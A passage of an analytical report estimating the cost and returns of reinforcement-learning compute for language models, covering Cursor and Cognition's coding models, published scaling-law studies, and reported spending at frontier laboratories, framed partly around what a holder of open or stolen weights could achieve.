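where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is what the attempt cost, and λ_e sets how heavily cost counts at effort level *e*, which the user chooses. Suppose that λ is 0.05 per dollar at medium effort and 0.01 at maximum effort, and that $2 of extra exploration raises the chance of success by five percentage points. At medium effort the exploration loses 0.10 and gains 0.05, so training discourages it. At maximum effort it loses only 0.02, so training encourages it. One run could therefore teach every effort level, whereas Moonshot had trained a separate specialist for each combination of field and effort level and then merged them. At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode and cost 81% less per task.

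RL on K3 costs more per token than RL on K2.5, because K3 has more than three times as many active parameters. The hypothetical run of one million rollouts at one million tokens each would cost roughly $2 million to $7 million on K3, compared with $0.7 million to $2.3 million on a model with 32 billion active parameters. However, larger models may need fewer steps. Feng and Bertoncini, of the start-up Applied Compute, trained a coding agent from K3 and found that 50 steps, which took less than a day, matched what a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days.

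On the day of K3's release, LMSYS (2026) reported a much smaller run, which trained only a small set of added weights for 12 hours and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 76.7%. Weaker models had passed 80% on that test long before, so the low starting score was probably due to the conditions of the run, such as a tight limit on length. The result shows that the software worked on a model this large, but it is weak evidence that the model gained new ability.

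On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra. RL closed about two-thirds of K3's gap to Astra on FrontierCode but only a sixth of the gap on Terminal-Bench 4, whose tasks represent several hours of work. K3 seldom succeeded at these tasks before RL, so RL had fewer successes to build on. More RL on longer tasks might have closed more of the gap, or the base model may have been too weak for that. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

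### Cursor's return to pretraining

When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the total behind Composer 2.5, base included, the run would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or $300–400 million at the prices used above. On 100,000 H100s it would take about 12 weeks. 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数"核弹* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, meant for general use as well as programming, that the companies had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs.

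Grok 4.5 appears to be that model. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained it jointly and released it on 8 July, and its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor's users. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI claimed advantages over some OpenAI and Anthropic models in speed, price and performance, but not over those companies' largest and newest models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor (2026) said the purchase would give it access to the largest fleet of GPUs in the world.

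The first results were not clearly better than those from open weights. In Cognition's table, Grok 4.6, the successor released in August, scored 20.3% on Terminal-Bench 4 and 48.0% on FrontierCode, below SWE-2 on both. Grok 4.7 followed in September with a new, larger base model and a longer RL run that concentrated on problems lasting many hours. It scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4 according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), or 37.6% according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, nearly double Grok 4.6's score and about 10 points above SWE-2's. On DeepSWE 1.1, where tasks are presumably shorter, Grok 4.7 scored 71.0% and SWE-2 scored 73.0%. That difference may mean little, because SpaceXAI and Cognition report scores more than two points apart for both Grok 4.6 and Fable 5.1 on this test, though they agree on GPT-5.6 Sol.

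SpaceXAI changed the base model and the RL at the same time, so Grok 4.7 is not evidence that long tasks require new pretraining, only that a company with plenty of compute chose to do it. Cursor had already used several times K2.5's pretraining compute to improve K2.5, and still judged a larger base worth perhaps $300 million or more.

### The price of one field

Cursor and Cognition aimed their RL at software engineering, and nearly all their published gains are in that field. For Grok 4.5, Cursor used a broader mix, including science problems and research papers, because Composer 2.5 had specialized in coding. If another field needed as much training as programming did for Composer 2, it would take additional compute equal to three times the base model's pretraining. The figure may be lower because some skills carry over between fields, but fields without runnable tests may need more grading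 for the same gain.

By these rough estimates, RL for one field costs $14–34 million, well below the cost of training a new frontier base model. A well-funded company could afford that, but it is far beyond a university group's budget. A state that stole a leading model could easily pay it, and K3's results suggest that the model could still improve even after extensive earlier RL, though each further gain might be only a few points.

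But Cursor and Cognition kept their position partly by switching to newer base models. K3, as Moonshot released it, beat SWE-1.7 on all four of Cognition's tests, and K2.5 had earlier matched Composer 1.5 on the public tests. Companies that build on open weights can download the next model when it appears and move their tasks and software to it. A thief who stole one model would have to steal its successor too, or keep paying for RL on weights that other developers had surpassed.

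## How much improvement more reinforcement learning compute buys

Cursor and Cognition published results for only one or two training budgets per base model, too few to show how the gains grow with compute. In scaling experiments, researchers record a model's score at many points as compute increases and fit a curve to the results. They have mostly used small models and mathematics problems, which keep these experiments affordable.

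### The shape of the learning curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the training set. The model made 16 attempts at each, and they recorded the share of correct attempts, or pass rate. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

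R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of GPU-hours spent, R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R_0 is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as training continues. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed to get half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, excluding the first 1,500 hours, and the second half stayed close to their prediction. The fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The table applies them to a model assumed to solve 25% of the problems before RL, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is probably too low for a GB200.

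| GPU-hours | Cost | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $10,000 | 21% | 33% |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 46% | 43% |
| 25,000 | $50,000 | 80% | 57% |
| 50,000 | $100,000 | 93% | 62% |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | 98% | 64% |
| 200,000 | $400,000 | 99% | 64% |

The first $50,000 raises the pass rate by 32 points, and the next $150,000 raises it by 7. Doubling the budget to $400,000 adds less than one point. Khatri and colleagues repeated a smaller run three times and put the margin of error on a fitted ceiling at about 2 points, so a gain of less than one point would be hard to tell from chance.

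The best settings also depend on the budget, so they differ between a research group with $20,000 and a company with $200,000. With a smaller batch of 768 attempts per update, the ceiling was lower (0.610), but the model reached half its gain after 2,542 GPU-hours. For the same assumed starting point, the smaller batch gives a pass rate of 59% after 10,000 GPU-hours, against 43% for the larger one. The larger batch overtakes it at around 40,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours.

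### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. As MiniMax had found, RL can stall when generation and training use different numerical precision. In an early version of Khatri and colleagues' method, reducing this mismatch by calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's update rule with CISPO, MiniMax's rule, also raised the ceiling substantially. Allowing rollouts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, but the run needed more than four times as many GPU-hours to reach half of its gain.

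Other choices mainly affected training speed. For example, sending new weights to the chips that generate responses immediately after each update reduced idle time, so the model approached about the same maximum performance sooner.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Reversing one choice at a time mainly slowed learning and hardly changed the performance ceiling. Less careful recipes failed at larger budgets. For example, their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of rollouts hit the length limit. Someone who copies an older published method could pay for more compute and end up with a worse model. Since ScaleRL is public, a weight holder can avoid this without repeating the experiments.

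Changing the model mattered more than any of these refinements to the finished recipe. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 17 billion active parameters. Its fitted ceiling was 0.710, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

### Larger models and repeated tasks

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied model size more systematically. They applied RL to seven Qwen2.5 models with the same architecture and between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on 500 held-out problems and fitted this law:

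log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, C is the RL compute in FLOP, and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) measures how efficiently a model with N parameters turns compute into fewer errors.

The fitted values of k are at most about 0.15. At k = 0.15, ten times as much compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. A model that fails 40% of problems would fail 28% after a tenfold increase in compute and 20% after a hundredfold increase.

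Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage shrank above 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute because it could take more training steps. Tan and colleagues' formula for k, fitted on models of up to 32 billion parameters, predicted the largest model's progress well.

Unlike the S-curve, this law has no ceiling below a perfect score. Khatri and colleagues fitted a similar power law to the first half of their longest run, and it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the run levelled off near 65%. The two studies probably observed different parts of the same curve. Tan and colleagues' runs reached about 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 100 H100-hours at the efficiency assumed earlier, while Khatri and colleagues fitted only data from after the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

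Tan and colleagues also tested what happens when good problems are scarce. They kept the total number of training examples fixed for a 7-billion-parameter model but drew them from smaller and smaller sets of problems. Training on each problem up to 25 times barely changed the results. At 100 repetitions the model began to overfit, learning the training problems at the expense of new ones. For short mathematics problems, a weight holder may therefore be able to reuse a modest set of problems in a much longer run.

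RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but added little in programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cursor's and Cognition's gains were likewise nearly all in the field they trained on.

### A better base makes RL go further

Scout's result suggests that the starting model matters more than the RL budget, but Scout differs from the smaller model in many ways. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a cleaner test, which Cursor ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B before it trained the larger Composer 2. Cursor gave three copies of the model different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then put each through the same brief fine-tuning and RL run. The copies that predicted Cursor's private code better before RL earned higher rewards after it. The test covered only three copies of one model, but it supports the idea that a better base model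 reaches higher rewards with the same RL compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the same relationship with many more models by using chess instead of language. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and applied RL to chess puzzles, rewarding them only if every move in the solution was correct. Using chess let the researchers control exactly what the models had seen, and the models were small enough that they could test 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

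Most of these runs were too short to reach a ceiling. Shen and colleagues therefore approximated the rising part of the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on a single try, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10^20 FLOP. The first term, f, is the expected score at C_ref. It depends on L_pt, the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicted held-out games before RL. The second term, g, is the number of points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens, T, and more weakly with the number of parameters, N.

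An example with invented numbers shows what this means for someone who cannot change the pretraining. Suppose a strong base model scores 40% after the reference amount of RL and gains 8 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, while a weak one scores 30% and gains 5. The weak model needs 100 times the reference amount to reach 40%, and the strong model would score 56% with that much RL.

The ranking of models by pretraining loss almost perfectly matched their ranking after a large amount of RL (a correlation of 0.99). Shen and colleagues then found the same pattern in language. They saved 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining on mostly mathematical text, and applied RL to them. The versions with more pretraining improved faster and scored higher after the same RL.

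The choice of pretrained model therefore affects both the starting score and how quickly RL improves it. When other developers release models with better pretraining, a developer using an older model needs more RL compute to match each of their gains. Continued pretraining, as Cursor did on Kimi K2.5, can reduce this disadvantage but requires additional compute.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer training a model from scratch must split the compute budget between pretraining and RL. In the chess experiments, it was best to use almost all of a small budget for pretraining, because RL did little to improve a poor starting model. As the budget grew, more pretraining brought smaller gains, and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% of total FLOP for the model with 20 million parameters.

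Shen and colleagues also used their fitted law to search for the best combination of model size, pretraining and RL at each budget. The best RL share was about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model was best, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was best. These shares correspond to a ratio f of RL compute to pretraining compute of about 0.25 to 0.39 in FLOP, and probably higher in dollars.

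DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used about 0.2% as many FLOP as its base model's pretraining, far below that range. Composer 2's added training used about three times as much compute as the pretraining of its base model, Kimi K2.5, which is far above the range. The chess result doesn't show that Cursor overspent, because Cursor had not paid for Kimi K2.5's pretraining and so could not have moved money from that stage to RL. For a developer that starts from existing weights, it makes sense to keep buying RL as long as the next gain is worth its price, even far beyond the share that would suit a developer starting from scratch.

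The RL compute budget is divided among generating rollouts, updating the weights and scoring the attempts. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, kept total FLOP roughly constant and varied this division. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights. For the 3-billion-parameter model with rewards from simple rules, training rewards were highest when updates took about 72% of the compute. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the steps of the working, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because the scoring model used some of the budget.

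Training rewards were a poor guide to test results. On two mathematics tests, the settings with the most updates usually did best for every type of reward. The best scores for the five types of reward ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, an eight-question difference that could easily be chance. Wilhelm and Kao also found that choosing the division of compute from small pilot runs did not improve results in a held-out test. Their work shows that two RL runs with the same FLOP count can result in quite different training, but it does not give a weight holder a reliable formula for dividing the compute.

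### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

The ceiling matters more to someone who holds the model's weights if RL only brings out solutions that the base model could already find. Researchers test whether it does by giving the model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves problem X in 30% of attempts and problem Y in 2%, and after RL it solves X in 90% of attempts and never solves Y. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only X.

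In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

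Lucky guesses could explain this result in mathematics, where a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 problems in a school-level set and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. They concluded that the base model limited what RL could achieve, whereas distillation could teach a model new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher. They suggested that more RL compute and tasks with many turns might remove the limit.

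As the previous section described, Composer 2's average score and its best score out of several attempts rose together during training. Cursor never trained on the same task twice and tested on held-out tasks, so the model was not just memorising solutions. A rise in the best of a few attempts is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings, because their base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained ones.

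In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and gave it up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a type of puzzle that the base model seldom solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a programming test, adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024.

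Cheng and colleagues also compared the approaches the model used on 240 questions, sampling 16 answers to each question before training and 16 after. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question. This does not prove that RL invented those approaches, because an approach that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues showed mathematically that changing how often a model picks each of its existing approaches can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

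In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could check this more directly by estimating the probability that a model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also often reinforced a wrong move that was already likely. Across all the puzzles, RL clearly raised pass@1, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models, and extra pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16.

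Most of this evidence suggests that RL strengthens abilities that the base model already has but may show very rarely. This can still be very useful to a weight holder, because a model that solves a problem in half its attempts is a practical tool, while one that solves it once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless someone can pick out the correct answer. The dispute matters more in the long run, because more compute alone won't help with a task that the model never solves. The holder would then need easier versions of the task, partial credit, or a model with better pretraining.

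### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

The curves above come from small models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns to RL compute for leading models in 2025. His essay on how little information RL gets from each FLOP came up in the discussion of long rollouts.

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against RL training compute and the other against the compute used to answer (inference compute). Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

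Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. More generally, matching an X-fold increase in inference compute takes about X² times as much RL compute, so ten times as much RL compute improves accuracy about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer.

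Ord checked the estimate against OpenAI's later chart for o3, in which accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 also fit the pattern, assuming each model had about ten times as much RL as the one before.

He also made a much rougher comparison with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that 100 times as much training compute had about the same effect as 1,000 times as much inference compute. If so, RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which was roughly the step between successive GPT generations. The millionfold figure comes from multiplying two uncertain estimates, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

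According to Ord, scaling up RL seemed to take little compute because developers had started with almost none. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He concluded in November 2025 that the leading companies might be able to increase RL compute another tenfold or hundredfold before further gains required much more total compute.

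A given amount of RL compute improves a model less if the model has already had a lot of RL, because returns depend on the total RL compute, including what the original developer used. If someone takes over such a model and adds a tenth of the developer's RL compute on similar tasks, the total rises by a factor of 1.1, which is about 4% of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase, accuracy would rise by about 0.6 points. A gain of 5 points would take slightly more RL compute than the developer had already used.

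The same amount of compute may improve a model much more in a field that its developer neglected, because the model is near the start of its learning curve there. This could help explain why Cognition gained less from RL on the heavily trained Kimi K3 than Cursor did on Kimi K2.5.

A weight holder could instead let the model work for longer. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL would cost $1 million and the holder spends $100,000 a year on running the model. By Ord's estimate, tripling the tokens per answer would bring a similar improvement to the extra RL, for another $200,000 a year. A company with millions of users would prefer the RL, because it pays for training once but for tokens with every answer. A small group or a government with a few specialised uses might prefer the longer answers.

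### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that, for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL. But it treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because the slope comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and outsiders don't know what else affected the results. Ord partly answers the objection about the axis, since OpenAI later published a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked. The evidence still comes from one company and mostly from one mathematics competition.

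The stronger objection is that better methods can change the slope. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable tests, though at much lower compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it took only a small share of the training budget. Since then, developers have probably improved their algorithms and training tasks, and have spent much of their effort on new fields instead of further progress in mathematics and programming.

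In the worked example from Khatri and colleagues' largest run, the pass rate rises by 20 points between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, compared with 15 points per tenfold increase in Ord's rule. The next tenfold increase adds less than one point because the model is close to its ceiling. An efficient method can therefore improve faster than Ord's rule for a while and then much more slowly. Further gains would require harder tasks or a better starting model.

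Epoch also argues that high inference costs don't last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, at a third of the cost. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. It adds that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the true decline may be slower.

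Someone limited to one set of weights would get only part of this benefit. Cheaper chips and faster serving software reduce the cost of running any model, including an old one. Other savings come from newer models that reach the same answer with fewer tokens or parameters, and getting those savings would require further training or a different model.

Epoch also notes that more RL lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. It agrees with Ord that this happens largely because RL lets a model make productive use of longer outputs. Longer answers from the existing model may therefore not replace RL for a holder who wants a new ability.

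### How far the curves reach

These experiments used far less compute than the largest known commercial runs on open weights. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GB200-hours, or at most a few times 10^23 FLOP, while Composer 2.5's added training is estimated at 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Tan and colleagues stopped at about 10^20 FLOP. The chess models were also smaller, with at most 1 billion parameters, compared with about 104 billion active parameters in Kimi K3.

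The tasks were also short. Khatri et al. capped most rollouts at about 14,000 tokens, while Composer 2.5 could use hundreds of thousands. Only the chess puzzles involved several turns, and their solutions were a few moves long. Khatri et al. and Tan et al. both leave RL for agents to future research. Improvement per GPU-hour could be lower for agents, since each score takes more tokens to produce.

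The experiments may understate what RL can do because Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. A commercial developer can keep adding tasks, as Cursor did when its model began to solve most of the existing ones. New tasks might raise the performance ceiling, but a curve fitted to one fixed set can't show by how much.

Researchers don't yet agree on which curve to use. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, observe that post-training follows less universal laws than pretraining, and that studies of RL report different relationships between compute and results. The differences between their predictions are small within the range each group measured and large beyond it. For a model with a 64% pass rate, the S-curve fitted to Khatri and colleagues' longest run predicts that ten times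 as much RL would add less than one point. Tan and colleagues' law, with k at 0.15, predicts about 11 points, and Ord's slope gives 15. A company deciding whether to follow a $1 million run with a $10 million one would probably have to run its own experiments to find out which of these applies to its model and tasks.

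## Reports and estimates of spending at the frontier laboratories

The leading laboratories have probably run much larger RL jobs than any in the published scaling experiments. They usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report about a rare disclosure. Apart from that disclosure, the public record consists of a few remarks by executives, charts without absolute figures, and outside estimates that rely heavily on those remarks and charts.

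### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's chart for o3, which Ord used to check his estimate of the returns to RL, shows o3 with ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters did not say what kind of compute this was. Epoch AI thinks it was almost certainly RL compute, because an early version of o1 on the same chart scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the chart showed total training compute, including pretraining, a model with so little would be unlikely to score that well.

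The tenfold figure comes from a company chart, which a well-argued outside analysis has interpreted. Neither source gives an absolute amount of compute. In May 2025 Epoch used DeepSeek-R1 as a rough stand-in for o1 because the two models had very similar benchmark scores. It concluded that the RL compute for o1 and o3 was probably less than the total compute of the largest training runs, but not by many orders of magnitude.

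DeepSeek's later figures weaken this reasoning, because they imply that R1-Zero's RL took only about a hundredth of the FLOP that Epoch had estimated. If o1's RL cost about the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1, o3's would have cost about $3 million. But o1 was probably a larger model than R1, which would have made its rollouts more expensive, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how efficiently it ran them.

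Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 essay that Epoch quotes that every developer was spending a small amount on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise this to "hundreds of millions and billions".

Amodei knew Anthropic's budget but presumably had to guess its competitors' budgets. Epoch was unsure whether his two small figures referred to particular models or were only illustrative. DeepSeek's $294,000 falls between those two figures, which makes his account of early 2025 more credible. His larger figures described what companies were trying to do, so they are not evidence that anyone later spent that much on a single model.

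### Grok 4 and GPT-5

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it described the model's RL as running at pretraining scale. If that meant equal compute, the ratio of RL to pretraining was about 1, compared with about 0.05 for R1 in GPU-hours. Epoch's outside estimate is that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million in total. An even split would put the RL at about $250 million, within the range that Amodei had said companies were aiming for.

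OpenAI has not published a comparable ratio for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, counting only the final run. Until late 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance.

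Epoch illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives the same performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining, so the ratio of post-training to pretraining spending rises from 1% to 10%.

Epoch also considered why OpenAI had not applied much more RL to GPT-4.5. Larger models need more time and compute for each experiment, and the extra post-training would have needed high-quality data that takes time to make. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals, especially Anthropic in programming, and in Epoch's view it scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as the schedule allowed. This explanation is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but it suggests that time, experiments and training tasks limited the company's RL as much as the cost of the final run did.

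A second rough estimate gives a much higher ratio of RL cost to pretraining cost. Suppose o1's RL cost $0.3 million, as R1's did, and each later model had ten times as much RL as the one before, as Ord assumed when he compared o1, o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5's RL would then have cost $30 million, compared with $20 million for pretraining in Epoch's example. The two estimates put the cost of GPT-5's RL between about a tenth and one and a half times that of its pretraining.

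Some developers were spending proportionally much less. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that laboratories generally spent little on RL, especially compared with pretraining. In January 2026 it estimated that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro had probably used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining by the time the model launched. Google used more for Gemini 3, but SemiAnalysis still considered the amount small compared with other laboratories. Its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen team was about 5%. SemiAnalysis did not explain how it arrived at these figures, which probably came from industry contacts.

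Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model despite the low figures for Google, so a developer could still compete in 2025 with mostly pretraining. OpenAI, by contrast, was competing with mostly RL on an old base model.

### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. 凤凰网 reports that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less. These included models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish accepted that publishing this would hurt Anthropic's competitive position somewhat. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

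backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed on Twitter that the figure includes RL. If so, RL alone also took less than 10^26 FLOP for most of these models. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. His earlier guess that pretraining alone took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models was too high, as the outside estimate for R1 had been, and he lowered it after the statement.

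At the prices and efficiency assumed throughout, 10^26 FLOP takes about 100 million H100-hours and costs about $200 million. The true cost could be much higher because RL uses less of the chips' peak speed than pretraining does. If half of the 10^26 FLOP were RL and ran at 5% of peak speed, the RL would cost about $560 million and the whole model about $650 million. Anthropic's limit on FLOP is therefore compatible with spending hundreds of millions of dollars on RL for one model, as Amodei had predicted, but also with spending far less.

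Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not depend on RL, so it can help separate gains from pretraining from gains from RL. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability.

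OpenAI's models show a larger gap. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The two companies measured loss on different text, and the models were not all tested for capability under the same settings. Small differences therefore mean little, but these inconsistencies are less likely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

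These results are consistent with SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o's base model. They also show that RL can greatly affect a model's ability. But they don't include GPU-hours, so someone who has a model's weights can't use them to work out how much compute it would take to reproduce the 22 points.

### Epoch AI's forecast

OpenAI scaled RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. In May 2025 Epoch AI wrote that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow.

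The calculation assumed a frontier of a little over 10^26 FLOP and an estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1's RL, a gap of about 170 times, or a little more than two tenfold steps. If RL compute grows tenfold every three to five months, it would close the gap in 7 to 11 months. With the lower figure of 6 × 10^21 FLOP for R1-Zero, the gap is about 17,000 times and would take 13 to 21 months to close. Correcting the hundredfold error in the starting point therefore delays the projected date when RL compute reaches the frontier by only six to ten months, to some time between mid-2026 and early 2027.

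Whether the forecast came true depends on what RL compute is compared with. Compared with the same model's pretraining, it came true for some developers within the year or soon after. xAI had claimed parity by July 2025, and Cursor's compute for post-training Composer 1.5 passed its base model's pretraining compute in early 2026. DeepSeek reported only "more than 10%" at the end of 2025, and Google and Alibaba were apparently at or below 5% not long before.

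Epoch's forecast, however, was about the largest training runs, which is a harder standard to meet. No developer has confirmed an RL run of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's statement rules out a run of that size for most of its 2026 models, and the estimate for Composer 2.5 is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth as much. A few of the largest models, including Grok 4's successors, may have reached 10^26 FLOP, but there is too little evidence to tell. Epoch had warned that a shortage of suitable tasks could hold RL back, and that experiments might add heavily to the compute it requires.

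The second half of the forecast, the slowdown to fourfold growth, is even harder to check, because no laboratory publishes RL compute for successive models. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it had only limited data on the training runs of closed models since early 2025. The article does give the growth of the companies' total compute, which limits how fast RL can grow in the long run. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

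### The estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI together

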